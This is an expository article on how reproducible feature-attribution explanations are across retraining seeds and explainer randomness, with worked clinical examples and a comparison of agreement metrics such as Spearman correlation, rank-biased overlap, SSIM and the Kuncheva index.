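# Reproducibility of feature-attribution explanations

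## What it means to reproduce an explanation

A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one for each input of a machine-learning model, representing how much that input contributed to one of the model's outputs. Lenders, hospitals and public agencies use these lists to justify automated decisions and guide the people who review them. An attribution is reproducible if someone who repeats the work gets the same list.

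Suppose a hospital trains a model to estimate a heart attack patient's risk of dying within 30 days. For one patient the model gives 26 percent, against 10 percent for a reference patient. The attribution assigns 12 of the 16 extra percentage points to the patient's age and 4 to low blood pressure. A month later an engineer trains the model again on the same records with the same code. The new model also gives 26 percent and is just as accurate overall, but the attribution now assigns 4 points to age and 12 to blood pressure. A doctor who asked for the leading factor would have been told age the first time and blood pressure the second.

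The hospital's numbers are invented, but researchers have found the same pattern in real models. In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021) repeatedly trained one type of neural network to detect fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays, changing only the random seed or the order of the training images. Accuracy stayed around 75 or 76 percent, but the explanations differed markedly between versions. In *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Matijevic and Yau (2026) report something similar for clinical risk models, where the networks they trained for an ensemble used the predictors in different ways. Their result matches the hospital's case less closely because each network saw a different resample of the patients, while the hospital's records stayed the same.

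### Where the randomness comes in

A learning task consists of the data, the quantity to predict and the type of model. Training on the task produces one particular model. Training a neural network, for instance, starts from random weights (the network's adjustable numbers), goes through the examples in shuffled order, and adjusts the weights a little at each step to reduce the network's error. Some training recipes also switch off randomly chosen parts of the network during training. All these random choices come from a generator whose output is determined by one starting number, the random seed. Reusing a seed gives the same shuffles, while changing it gives different ones and usually a slightly different model.

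Retraining a model with a different random seed can also change the prediction itself. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) describes a simulation in which researchers fitted models 100 times to data from 500 patients and recorded the risk each fit assigned to one person, whose true risk was 0.381. The predicted risk varied even when the training data stayed the same and only the seed changed. Predictions varied more for neural networks than for logistic regression, both in the simulation and on records from GUSTO-I, a large trial of heart-attack treatments. The hospital could therefore have got two different predictions instead of 26 percent both times.

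An explainer is an algorithm that computes attributions from a trained model. Some explainers use randomness, so rerunning one on the same model and patient can produce a different explanation. Such differences are called explainer variation. Differences that arise from retraining the model are called training variation.

### Four ways to compute an attribution

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players who earned it. In an attribution the features are the players. Write $v(S)$ for the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. With $d$ features in all, feature $i$ receives

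$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all features. The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ joins the features already in $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ if the features arrive in random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average change that a feature makes on arrival.

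*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) works through the simplest interesting case, the model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$. In a clinical reading, $x_1$ is 1 if the pulse is fast, $x_2$ is 1 if blood pressure is low, and the model raises an alarm (output 1) only when both hold. The patient has both signs. An absent feature still needs a value, which here comes from a reference patient with neither sign. Then $v(\emptyset)=0$, $v(\{1\})=f(1,0)=0$, $v(\{2\})=f(0,1)=0$ and $v(\{1,2\})=1$. If pulse is added first, it contributes 0 and blood pressure contributes 1; the other order swaps these contributions. Each feature therefore averages ½, and these averages sum to the difference between the patient's output and the reference patient's.

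If the reference patient instead has a fast pulse but normal blood pressure, $(1,0)$, pulse changes nothing in either order and gets 0, while blood pressure gets 1. The two answers differ because they use different reference patients, and neither is an error.

SHAP, the explainer that Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on the Shapley value, usually replaces the single reference patient with background data, a sample of ordinary cases, and averages over them:

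$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}_Z\big[f(x_S,Z_{\text{rest}})\big].$$

Here $x_S$ holds the patient's own values for the features in $S$, and a background case $Z$ supplies the others. If half the ordinary patients are of type $(0,0)$ and half are of type $(1,0)$, the attribution is the average of the two results above, which is ¼ for pulse and ¾ for blood pressure. If we instead draw a single background case at random, the result is either (½, ½) or (0, 1). Real samples are larger, commonly a hundred cases, which reduces this variation but doesn't remove it.

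Sampling is a further source of chance. The exact formula requires the model's output for all $2^d$ subsets of features, which becomes infeasible beyond about 20 features, so the general-purpose version of SHAP evaluates only a sample of the subsets. Lundberg and Lee proved that their class of explanations has a unique solution with certain desirable properties, but the solution is unique only once $v$ has been chosen, and a sampling program returns an estimate of it.

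LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, takes another route. It generates random variations of the input, asks the model for its output on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving nearby variations more weight:

$$\min_{g}\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2+\Omega(g).$$

In this formula, $g$ is the linear model, $\pi_x(z)$ is the weight of variation $z$, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty that keeps the number of features small. The coefficients of the fitted model are the attribution. A new run fits the model to different points, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that users give too little attention to this and other sources of uncertainty in LIME.

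Integrated Gradients needs no sampling. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). It moves in a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$ and adds up, along the way, how strongly the output responds to each feature:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

For the pulse-and-pressure model with baseline $(0,0)$, the integral is $\int_0^1\alpha\,d\alpha=\tfrac12$ for each feature, which equals the Shapley value. With baseline $(1,0)$, the attributions are $(0,1)$, which also equal the Shapley values.

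A saliency map gives the size of the output's slope with respect to each feature, $|\partial f/\partial x_i|$, at the input itself. For an image, it shows which pixels the output is most sensitive to. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied it to image classifiers. Because it uses the slope at only one point, it can miss a feature that matters a great deal. Sarpong and Commey give the example $f(x)=1-e^{-5x}$ at $x=1$. Increasing $x$ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, which is also the value Integrated Gradients gives. The slope at $x=1$ is only 0.034 because the curve has flattened out.

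Given a fixed model and fixed settings, Integrated Gradients and saliency maps return the same numbers every time, apart from rounding, so they have no explainer variation. They are still subject to training variation, because retraining the network produces a different function with different gradients, so the attributions can change too.

### Three levels of reproducibility

Researchers use "reproducible", "replicable" and "repeatable" in conflicting ways. *Reproducibility of Machine Learning* (Albertoni, Colantonio et al., 2023) diagrams the competing definitions, and *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch et al., 2024) identifies eight distinct topics under the one label in 101 papers. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (McDermott, Marinsek et al., 2019) proposes the most useful division for explanations, though it was designed for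 medical applications. It separates whether a result holds again under technically, statistically or conceptually identical conditions.

Technical replicability means getting the exact published numbers from the same code and data. The hospital's explanation is technically replicable if age gets 12 points again when the engineer reruns everything with the original seed.

An explanation is statistically reproducible if the same finding recurs, within a stated tolerance, when random choices that shouldn't affect it are made again, such as the random seed or the division of the data into training and test sets. For example, if age has the largest attribution, at 12 points, a change to 11.8 under a new seed shouldn't matter, but a change in which feature ranks first should.

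Conceptual replicability means that a result holds in every setting its description covers. McDermott and colleagues point out that this depends on how much the researcher claims. "Age ranked highest in this model" applies only to that model, while "age is the main driver of death after a heart attack" should also hold for another hospital's patients, another reasonable type of model and another explainer.

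McDermott and colleagues found that medical machine learning had a poor record on all three. About 13 percent of the papers they reviewed released their code, 38 percent reported how much their results varied, and 19 percent used more than one dataset. Those figures concern results in general, mostly measures of accuracy. Attributions have to meet the same requirements, and they are harder to reproduce because two models can be equally accurate but rely on different features.

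*Reproducibility in machine learning for medical imaging* (Colliot, Thibeau-Sutre and Burgos, 2022) keeps these levels under slightly different names and adds measurement reproducibility. This is how much a value computed for one patient changes when the input varies, for instance between two scans of that patient. In the hospital example, measuring it would mean taking the patient's blood pressure again and checking whether the explanation changes.

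### What a fixed seed secures

Fixing and publishing the seed, the usual advice for making machine learning reproducible, may not be enough even for the technical level. Colliot and colleagues list other things that must match, including the data split, the software versions, the model of graphics processor and how the program divides its work into parallel threads. In *Deep Learning Reproducibility and Explainable AI (XAI)*, Leventi-Peetz and Östreich (2022) ran one trained image classifier on two machines. It identified a cocker spaniel with probability 0.56762594 on one and 0.56761914 on the other. This difference is harmless in a single prediction. They also cite findings that hidden default settings in modern software can affect both a model's performance and whether training is reproducible, even after a programmer has set every seed.

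Suppose everything except the random seed is fixed, and that 60 of every 100 seeds produce a model for which age ranks first, while the other 40 produce one for which blood pressure does. Two engineers who each draw their own seed will agree on the top feature with probability $0.6^2+0.4^2=0.52$, whereas two who both use seed 42 will always agree. Publishing the seed therefore raises the rate of agreement from 52 to 100 percent but leaves the 60–40 split unchanged. This is useful for an auditor checking that the hospital did what it said it did, but it gives no reason to think that age ranks first because of anything about age rather than because of the choice of seed.

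*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports an experiment in which 50 models were trained on the same data with different seeds. The relative ranking of 102 pairs of features, 23 percent of the total, was unstable across the models.

### An explanation as a draw from a distribution

The 60–40 split suggests a better way to think about the object itself. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, start from a query

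$$Q=(D,\mathcal{T},\mathcal{M},\mathcal{E},x),$$

which specifies the data, the prediction task, the type of model, the explainer and the input to explain. Running the query means training a model and computing an attribution, $\phi(x;s_m,s_e)$, where $s_m$ is the seed for training and $s_e$ the seed for the explainer. The query doesn't mention the seeds. So it determines a probability distribution over attributions, and any one attribution is a single draw from it, much as one blood-pressure reading is a draw from the readings that a patient might have given that morning.

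For the hospital, the division looks like this:

| Ingredient | In the hospital's case | From run to run |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The same patient records | Same |
| Task | Death within 30 days | Same |
| Type of model | A neural network of given size and training recipe | Same |
| Explainer | SHAP, with 100 background cases from the records | Same |
| Input | The one patient | Same |
| Training seed | Starting weights, order of examples | New |
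| Explainer seed | Which 100 background cases | New |

The rule for choosing the background cases stays the same while the cases themselves change. If the hospital replaced its hundred random cases with a handful of typical patients, it would change the rule, and Hwang and colleagues stress that this changes the quantity SHAP estimates. Switching between the two reference patients in the pulse-and-pressure example had the same effect. Control over the explainer's randomness can also be incomplete. In Hwang and colleagues' experiments, the seed for the background cases did not necessarily control SHAP's sampling of feature subsets.

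Reproducibility now has a definition that somebody can estimate. Take two independent draws $\phi$ and $\phi'$, a measure of disagreement $\delta$ and a threshold $\tau$. Hwang and colleagues look at

$$p_Q(\tau)=\Pr\big[\delta(\phi,\phi')>\tau\mid Q\big],$$

the probability that two runs differ by more than the threshold, and say that a query has "explanation multiplicity" if this probability reaches a level fixed in advance. Let $\delta$ be 1 when the leading factor differs and 0 when it doesn't, with any threshold between them. The hospital's $p_Q$ is then 48 percent. Varying $s_m$ alone isolates the share due to training, and varying $s_e$ alone the share due to the explainer.

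Theoretical computer science has a definition that sounds like this one and works nearly the other way round. For Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility in Learning*, an algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ is $\rho$-reproducible if

$$\Pr_{s_1,s_2,r}\big[\mathcal{A}(s_1;r)=\mathcal{A}(s_2;r)\big]\ge 1-\rho.$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are two separate samples from the same population, and $r$ is the algorithm's internal randomness, which is set by a seed and is the same in both runs. Hwang and colleagues instead keep the data fixed and change the seed.

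In Impagliazzo and colleagues' work, the shared seed produces the agreement. Say two laboratories estimate the share of patients with a fast pulse, each from its own sample, and get 0.412 and 0.418. They divide the scale into intervals of width 0.1, starting from a random offset set by the shared seed, and each reports the midpoint of the interval containing its estimate. They will report the same number unless a boundary lies between 0.412 and 0.418, which has a probability of 0.006/0.1, or 6 percent. If each laboratory drew its own offset, they would practically never report the same number. For estimates of this kind, guaranteeing a chance of disagreement of at most $\rho$ increases the required sample by a factor of about $1/\rho^2$, or roughly a hundredfold when $\rho$ is 10 percent.

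Neither property implies the other. An explanation method that used no randomness anywhere would pass Hwang and colleagues' test automatically, and a fresh sample of patients might still overturn its answer. Conversely, two hospitals with different patients and a shared seed could satisfy Impagliazzo and colleagues' definition by both naming age under seed 42 and both naming blood pressure under seed 43. A closer relative of the hospital's problem is the older notion of a pseudodeterministic algorithm, from which Impagliazzo and colleagues took their inspiration. It keeps the input, redraws the internal randomness and asks for the same output. (They have since said they will call their own property "replicability", in line with current usage in computing.)

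McDermott and colleagues' statistical level includes both new seeds and new data splits. New seeds are the milder test because each patient record stays in the same split. An explanation that fails this test is unlikely to hold up when the patients change too.

### Reproducible, faithful and true

The hospital's two attributions contradict each other, but both may be correct. Suppose the first model adds 12 points for the patient's age and 4 for the low blood pressure, while the second adds 4 for age and 12 for blood pressure. For models that only add, the Shapley values are exactly these numbers. Each attribution is then faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects what its model does, and the two differ because the models differ.

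A patient who wants to contest a hospital model's decision needs to know what that model relied on, not what another model would have relied on. But doctors and researchers also read attributions as evidence about patients, which they use to decide which risk factor to treat or which measurement to study next. For that purpose, a leading factor that depends on the seed is of almost no use, however faithful it is to the model. Faithfulness to one model and stability across seeds can conflict, and *The Attribution Impossibility* argues that no complete ranking can satisfy both when features are strongly correlated.

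An explanation can also be reproducible without being faithful. Guided backpropagation is an explainer for image classifiers that works like a saliency map, except that it discards negative signals as it traces the output back to the pixels. It involves no sampling, so it returns the same picture every time for a given model and image. Sarpong and Commey recount that when Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained classifiers with random values, which destroys what the classifiers have learned, the pictures stayed visually similar. An explanation that looks much the same for a trained network and a randomized one can't be describing what the trained network learned, and rerunning the explainer would not reveal this.

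A faithful explanation is not necessarily true of the world. Colliot and colleagues illustrate the general point with measurements of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. Many studies have found that it is smaller on average in people with Alzheimer's disease. If a scanner defect turned out to have distorted the volumes in all of these patients' images, the finding would have been reproduced many times but would still not count as knowledge.

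Watson and colleagues describe models for diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays that had learned to detect features such as a metal token that radiologists place in the picture, which identified the hospital where the X-ray was taken. Because some hospitals had more pneumonia than others, this worked fairly well, and a model ranked a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it about 77 percent of the time. An attribution that highlighted the token would be faithful to such a model but wrong about what indicates pneumonia. It could also recur after every retraining, since the token would still be in the images. The models failed on X-rays from hospitals outside their training data, and only a test at McDermott and colleagues' conceptual level, with patients from somewhere else, would have revealed this failure.

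## Measuring whether two explanations agree

The probability that two runs disagree depends on how one measures disagreement. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations, sorted their metrics into 41 groups and found no consensus on which to use. Even when researchers rerun an explainer on one model and one input, some count how often the results are exactly identical, while others average a distance between runs, according to an online catalogue from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence.

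The choice can decide the outcome. Take two runs that explain the same prediction with six features:

$$\phi=(0.10,\,0.09,\,0.08,\,0.07,\,0.06,\,0.05),\qquad \phi'=(0.07,\,0.06,\,0.05,\,0.10,\,0.09,\,0.08).$$

Features 1, 2 and 3 lead in one run, and features 4, 5 and 6 lead in the other.

### Comparing the numbers

Euclidean distance adds up the squared changes and takes the root:

$$\lVert\phi-\phi'\rVert=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i(\phi_i-\phi'_i)^2}.$$

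Every attribution in the example moved by 0.03, so the Euclidean distance is $\sqrt{6\times0.03^2}\approx0.073$. This measure ignores rank. The distance would also be 0.073 if all six attributions had risen by 0.03, which would have left their order unchanged.

Cosine similarity measures the angle between the two lists:

$$\cos(\phi,\phi')=\frac{\sum_i\phi_i\phi'_i}{\lVert\phi\rVert\,\lVert\phi'\rVert}=\frac{0.0328}{0.0355}\approx0.92.$$

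A cosine similarity of 1 means that one explanation's list of attributions is a positive multiple of the other's, so doubling every attribution in one list doesn't change the similarity. When all the attributions are positive and of similar size, the cosine is close to 1 even if the two explanations rank the features differently.

*No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case of two measures giving different results. The study used attributions to explain a neural network's uncertainty about wine quality, and recomputed each explanation with new seeds. The repeated SHAP explanations had an average cosine similarity of 0.964 but an average rank correlation of only 0.005, so the order of the eleven features was practically random. This is probably because the features had almost equal shares of the attribution. The entropy of the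 attributions, which measures how evenly they are spread, averaged 2.378, close to the $\ln 11\approx2.398$ of a perfectly even spread.

### Comparing the order

Spearman's correlation compares ranks. If $D_i$ is the number of places that feature $i$ moves and there are no ties,

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_iD_i^2}{d(d^2-1)}.$$

Each feature in the example moves three places, so Spearman's correlation is $1-324/210\approx-0.54$. It does not use the sizes of the attributions, and it gives every part of the ranking equal weight. With 50 features, swapping the top two lowers it from 1 to 0.9999, and so does swapping the bottom two. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown proved in *On the Use of Spearman’s Rho* that it is the natural measure of stability for someone who plans to combine rankings by averaging each feature's rank.

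Readers often look only at the top few features. For the sets $A$ and $B$ of the $k$ highest-ranked features in each run, the Jaccard overlap is

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

In the example, the two top-3 sets have no features in common, so $J=0$. Jaccard overlap ignores the order of features within the top $k$ and all features below it. The cutoff also makes it sensitive to trivial changes, since a feature that drops from third place to fourth leaves the top-3 set even if its attribution fell by only 0.0001.

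Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, introduced rank-biased overlap for lists such as search results, where the top matters most. Let $A_\ell$ be the share of features that two rankings have in common among their first $\ell$. For complete rankings of $d$ features, Hwang and colleagues use the form

$$\mathrm{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{\ell=1}^{d}p^{\ell-1}A_\ell+p^d.$$

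The persistence $p$ lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller value puts more weight on the top ranks. The example has $A_\ell=0,0,0,\tfrac12,\tfrac45,1$, and with $p=5/6$ its overlap is 0.51. Swapping the top two of six features lowers the overlap from 1 to 0.83, while swapping the bottom two lowers it only to 0.98. Hwang and colleagues set $p=1-1/d$ so that the comparison covers the whole ranking. As a side effect, swapping the top two features lowers the overlap by exactly $1/d$, which is 0.17 with six features but only 0.02 with fifty.

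These rankings all need rules for signs and ties. Hwang and colleagues rank features by absolute size, so a feature that goes from raising the risk by 0.10 to lowering it by 0.10 keeps its place. Ties arise when an explainer gives many features exactly zero, as LIME does when it keeps only a few. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, note that breaking ties by a fixed label inflates agreement, because the tied items then appear in the same order in both lists. Breaking ties at random adds noise. The choice between these two rules changed the score by more than the usual two-decimal precision in 10 percent of their comparisons of real search results and 66 percent of those of synthetic rankings. Their formula averages the score over all possible ways of breaking the ties, which avoids both problems.

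### Comparing heatmaps

For images, many researchers use the structural similarity index (SSIM), which engineers developed to judge the quality of compressed pictures. It compares two images $A$ and $B$ within a small window, usually 11 by 11 pixels, and averages the result over all window positions:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu_A\mu_B+C_1)(2\sigma_{AB}+C_2)}{(\mu_A^2+\mu_B^2+C_1)(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2)}.$$

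Here $\mu$ is the average brightness in the window, $\sigma^2$ the variance and $\sigma_{AB}$ the covariance. The constants, 0.0001 and 0.0009 for brightness between 0 and 1, prevent division by zero.

*Understanding SSIM* (2020) shows that the index is too sensitive to differences near black. By the formula, a uniformly black patch and one 2 steps brighter (out of 255) score 0.62, although a person can hardly tell them apart. The same difference near white leaves the score at almost exactly 1. This matters for attributions because a heatmap is mostly dark if most pixels contribute little.

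Dark areas can also raise the score. Suppose two heatmaps of 224 by 224 pixels are each black except for one bright square of 20 by 20 pixels, and the squares are far apart. The score is exactly 1 wherever both windows are black, and fewer than 4 percent of the windows touch either square, so the average is at least 0.96 even though the two explanations highlight entirely different places. Their intersection over union, the Jaccard overlap of the highlighted pixels, is 0. *Evaluating Explainability*, a framework for medical imaging, reports both measures and the mean squared error when it compares heatmaps of synthetic mammograms at different radiation doses and rotations. Watson and colleagues instead based their consistency score on a classifier.

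### What chance alone would give

If two runs each pick $k$ of $d$ features at random, each feature in one set has probability $k/d$ of also being in the other, so the sets share $k^2/d$ features on average. Two random top-five sets therefore share an average of 2.5 features when $d$ is 10, but only 0.025 when $d$ is 1,000. Jaccard overlap doesn't account for this difference. Two top-five sets that share three features have an overlap of 3/7 in both cases, although three is close to chance when $d$ is 10 and far above chance when $d$ is 1,000.

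The index from Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, corrects for this. If the two sets share $r$ features,

$$I=\frac{r-k^2/d}{k-k^2/d}.$$

Kuncheva's consistency index measures the overlap between two sets of $k$ features, corrected for the overlap expected by chance. Identical sets score 1, and random sets score 0 on average. If two sets of five share three features, the index is 0.20 when there are ten features to choose from and 0.60 when there are a thousand. Kuncheva also showed that the uncorrected Jaccard overlap of random sets rises with $k$, so a longer shortlist looks more stable even when its features are chosen at random. The index ignores the order of features within each set and requires both sets to be the same size.

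The other measures need a reference level too. One way to get it is to shuffle the six numbers in the example at random and compare the result with the original list:

| Measure | Identical lists | The example | Average shuffle | Worst shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 0 | 0.073 | 0.059 (root mean square) | 0.084 |
| Cosine similarity | 1 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Spearman correlation | 1 | −0.54 | 0 | −1 |
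| Top-3 Jaccard overlap | 1 | 0 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Rank-biased overlap, $p=5/6$ | 1 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Kuncheva index, top 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

On every measure, the two runs agree less than a random shuffle would. The cosine of 0.92 is high only because no reordering of these numbers can bring it below 0.90. The rank-biased overlap of 0.51 is the lowest value that two complete rankings of six features can have at this persistence, so it does not indicate half agreement.

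With more than two runs, one can average the Kuncheva index over all pairs. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, offer a version that also handles sets of different sizes. They had checked 15 existing measures against five desirable properties, including correction for chance, and found none that had them all. Their own measure is

$$\hat\Phi=1-\frac{\frac1d\sum_f s_f^2}{\frac{\bar k}{d}\left(1-\frac{\bar k}{d}\right)},$$

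where $\bar k$ is the average number of features selected and $s_f^2$ is the variance, across runs, of a variable that equals 1 when a run selects feature $f$ and 0 when it doesn't. The denominator is the variance to expect from random selection. This turns out to be the same as Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement between doctors who sort patients into categories, and a relative of the intraclass correlation used for medical measurements. The runs correspond to the doctors and the features to the patients. Existing theory for kappa therefore supplies confidence intervals, along with a conventional scale on which values below 0.40 are poor and values above 0.75 excellent.

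Heatmaps also have a chance level. If an attribution map carries no information about location, the share of attribution inside a lesion should equal the lesion's share of the image. *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction* uses this as its reference value. As with features, two heatmaps each highlighting a random tenth of the pixels will overlap on a hundredth of the image on average.

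### Dirichlet and Mallows models

Random shuffling is an easy baseline to beat, because two runs on the same data and the same patient should have much in common. Hwang and colleagues therefore compare their results with random models in which the runs share some structure.

For Euclidean distance they use the Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to divide a fixed total at random. It splits a total attribution $T$ among the $d$ features so that a leading group of $r$ features receives a fraction $\rho$ of it on average. A concentration parameter $\kappa$ controls how closely each draw follows the average split. For two independent draws $X$ and $Y$,

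$$\mathbb{E}\lVert X-Y\rVert^2=2T^2\cdot\frac{1-\sum_i a_i^2}{1+\kappa}.$$

Here $a_i$ is the average share of feature $i$, which is $\rho/r$ inside the leading group and $(1-\rho)/(d-r)$ outside it. Hwang and colleagues set $T=0.4$, make the leading group a third of the features, and try $\rho$ from 0.6 to 0.8 and $\kappa$ from 5 to 15. For six features, the square root of this expression lies between 0.12 and 0.20. They count a pair of runs as disagreeing if its distance exceeds the lowest value in the range. The example, at 0.073, would not count as disagreeing, although its entire top three changed. In their SHAP experiments, Euclidean distance likewise flagged almost no pairs, while rank-based measures flagged many.

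The model's assumptions partly account for this. It allows only positive attributions, whereas real SHAP values can be negative, and it uses the same total for everyone. If a low-risk patient's attributions are all positive and add up to 0.05, two lists of them can be at most about 0.07 apart. That patient's explanation could change completely and the distance would still be below the threshold.

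For rankings they use the Mallows model. It starts from a central ranking $\pi_0$ and generates variations on it with probability

$$\Pr(\pi)\propto q^{K(\pi,\pi_0)},$$

where $K$ counts the pairs of features that the two rankings put in opposite order. At $q=0$ every draw equals the central ranking, and as $q$ approaches 1 all orders become equally likely. Hwang and colleagues simulate pairs of rankings at $q=0.3$, 0.4 and 0.5, and take the smallest of the three average distances as the threshold. The model assumes that any two neighbours in the central ranking are equally likely to change places. In real attributions, features at 0.100 and 0.099 will do so far more often than features at 0.100 and 0.020.

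Hwang and colleagues chose values of $q$ around 0.4 because these matched the variability they had observed. They call the models yardsticks, and exceeding the threshold is not a significance test. Falling below it is no assurance of quality either. The probability that two Mallows rankings have the same feature on top is

$$\frac{1-q}{1+q}\cdot\frac{1+q^d}{1-q^d},$$

which is 54 percent for six features at $q=0.3$. Even the most stable of the three settings thus produces a different leading factor 46 percent of the time, about as often as the hospital whose explanations split 60–40 between age and blood pressure.

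### One patient or the average patient

A local explanation concerns one prediction. A global one describes the model's behaviour over many cases, commonly through the average absolute attribution

$$I_i=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}|\phi_i(x_n)|.$$

The absolute value keeps a feature that raises the risk for some patients and lowers it for others from cancelling out.

Global rankings can be stable when local ones are not. Suppose that, for every patient, attributions vary normally between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02, around a mean of 0.10 for age and 0.09 for blood pressure. Age then ranks first for a given patient in 64 percent of runs, and the top feature is the same in two runs only 54 percent of the time. If the errors are independent between patients, averaging over 100 patients cuts the standard deviation to 0.002, and age ranks first globally in practically every run. Errors shared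 by all patients do not average out. They can arise when SHAP uses the same background sample for every patient, or when retraining makes the model rely more on blood pressure for all patients.

The global leading factor can also change when no individual patient's does. Say 90 patients have attributions of 0.05 for age and 0.04 for blood pressure in both runs. For another ten, age gets 0.02 in both runs, while blood pressure gets 0.10 in the first and 0.12 in the second. The global leading factor then switches from age (averaging 0.047 against 0.046) to blood pressure (0.048 against 0.047).

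A stable global ranking is no evidence that an individual patient's explanation is stable. Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, similarly distinguish judging the explanation of a single decision from choosing a model whose explanations are good on average. For single decisions, they propose "reiteration similarity", an explainer's tendency to give the same explanation when rerun on the same case.

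### How much disagreement to tolerate

Researchers should choose the measure and the threshold before they see the results. Otherwise, with so many measures available, they may drift towards the one that makes their method look most stable, a danger Nogueira and colleagues mention in their review. The choice should depend on how the explanation will be used. Amparore and colleagues note that the same clinical decision might need very different explanations for a patient, a doctor and a data analyst.

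If a patient hears only the top factor, agreement should be measured by how often a rerun would rank a different factor first or reverse the top factor's direction, and agreement in fifth place can be ignored. A doctor who reads the actual numbers needs a tolerance in percentage points, small enough that a change within it would not alter the treatment.

A laboratory choosing biomarkers, which are measurable signs of a disease, might select 20 genes out of 2,000 to test. Their order hardly matters because it will test all 20, and two lists chosen at random would share only 0.2 genes on average. If two runs with different seeds share 15 genes, the Kuncheva index is 0.75, at the edge of "excellent" on the conventional scale. A quarter of the laboratory's work would still go to different genes depending on the seed, and whether that is acceptable depends on what the tests cost. Set overlap can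 also be too strict here, because it counts two nearly interchangeable genes as a complete mismatch. *On the Stability of Feature Selection in the Presence of Feature Correlations* (Sechidis, Papangelou and colleagues, 2019) addresses how to measure stability in this situation.

A heatmap is useful to a radiologist if it directs attention to the right part of the image. A pixel-by-pixel score can fall considerably when the highlighted area shifts a few pixels within the same lesion, which does not affect the heatmap's usefulness. If most of the image stays black, SSIM may barely change even when the highlighted area moves to the other lung, which matters a great deal. A suitable test would measure how often two runs highlight the same anatomical region, or whether the centres of their highlighted areas are closer together than the width of the smallest lesion the radiologist needs to find.

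## Variation from the explainer when the model is fixed

Explainer variation is the difference between explanations when the explainer is rerun on the same fixed model. It is sampling error, so ordinary statistics can predict its size and how much computation is needed to reduce it.

### A Kernel SHAP run, step by step

Kernel SHAP is the version of SHAP that works with any type of model. Suppose the hospital's model has 20 features and the hospital wants to explain one patient's risk.

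The program starts by randomly drawing background data, say 100 patients from the training records. Another draw might include slightly older patients, and the patient's own age would seem less unusual by comparison.

Next it draws coalitions, which are sets of features to treat as present. This draw is random too. Twenty features have about a million coalitions, and the documentation of the SHAP software gives a default budget of $2d+2048$, or 2,088 here. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, describe the basic method as drawing each coalition $S$ with probability

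$$p(S)\propto\frac{1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}.$$

This sampling favours very small and very large coalitions. With 20 features, 30 percent of the draws contain either a single feature or all but one, and fewer than 3 percent contain exactly ten.

The program then computes $v(S)$ for each coalition by averaging the model's predictions over the background patients. This takes 2,088 × 100 = 208,800 predictions and is deterministic as long as the model always gives the same output for the same input.

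Finally, the program fits the attributions by least squares:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(v(\emptyset)+\sum_{i\in S_j}\phi_i-v(S_j)\Big)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i\phi_i=f(x)-v(\emptyset).$$

This step is also deterministic. If the program used every coalition, weighted by $p(S)$, the solution would be exactly the Shapley values for the chosen background.

Shapley values can be computed exactly for models with few features. The default budget covers every coalition for up to 11 features, since $2^{11}=2{,}048$, and the R package kernelshap computes exact values by default for up to eight. These values are exact only for the background sample used, so a new sample gives another set of exact values.

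### LIME

For a table of patient data, LIME's random variations are artificial patients, 5,000 by default. LIME draws them around the real patient from a normal distribution scaled to each feature's spread in the training data. The randomness comes from this sampling. LIME then weights each artificial patient by $\exp(-\text{distance}^2/\gamma^2)$, where distance is measured from the real patient, $\gamma=\tfrac34\sqrt d$, and $d$ is the number of features. Finally, it selects a few features and fits its linear model by ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients.

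Amparore and colleagues ran LIME and SHAP 50 times each on one prediction of caffeine use from ten personal traits. LIME's choice of four features varied between runs, while SHAP's stayed the same because its budget of 5,000 feature subsets (coalitions) exceeded the 1,024 that ten features allow. SHAP also became unstable on datasets with 15, 30 and 279 features, and they concluded that it is not generally more stable than LIME.

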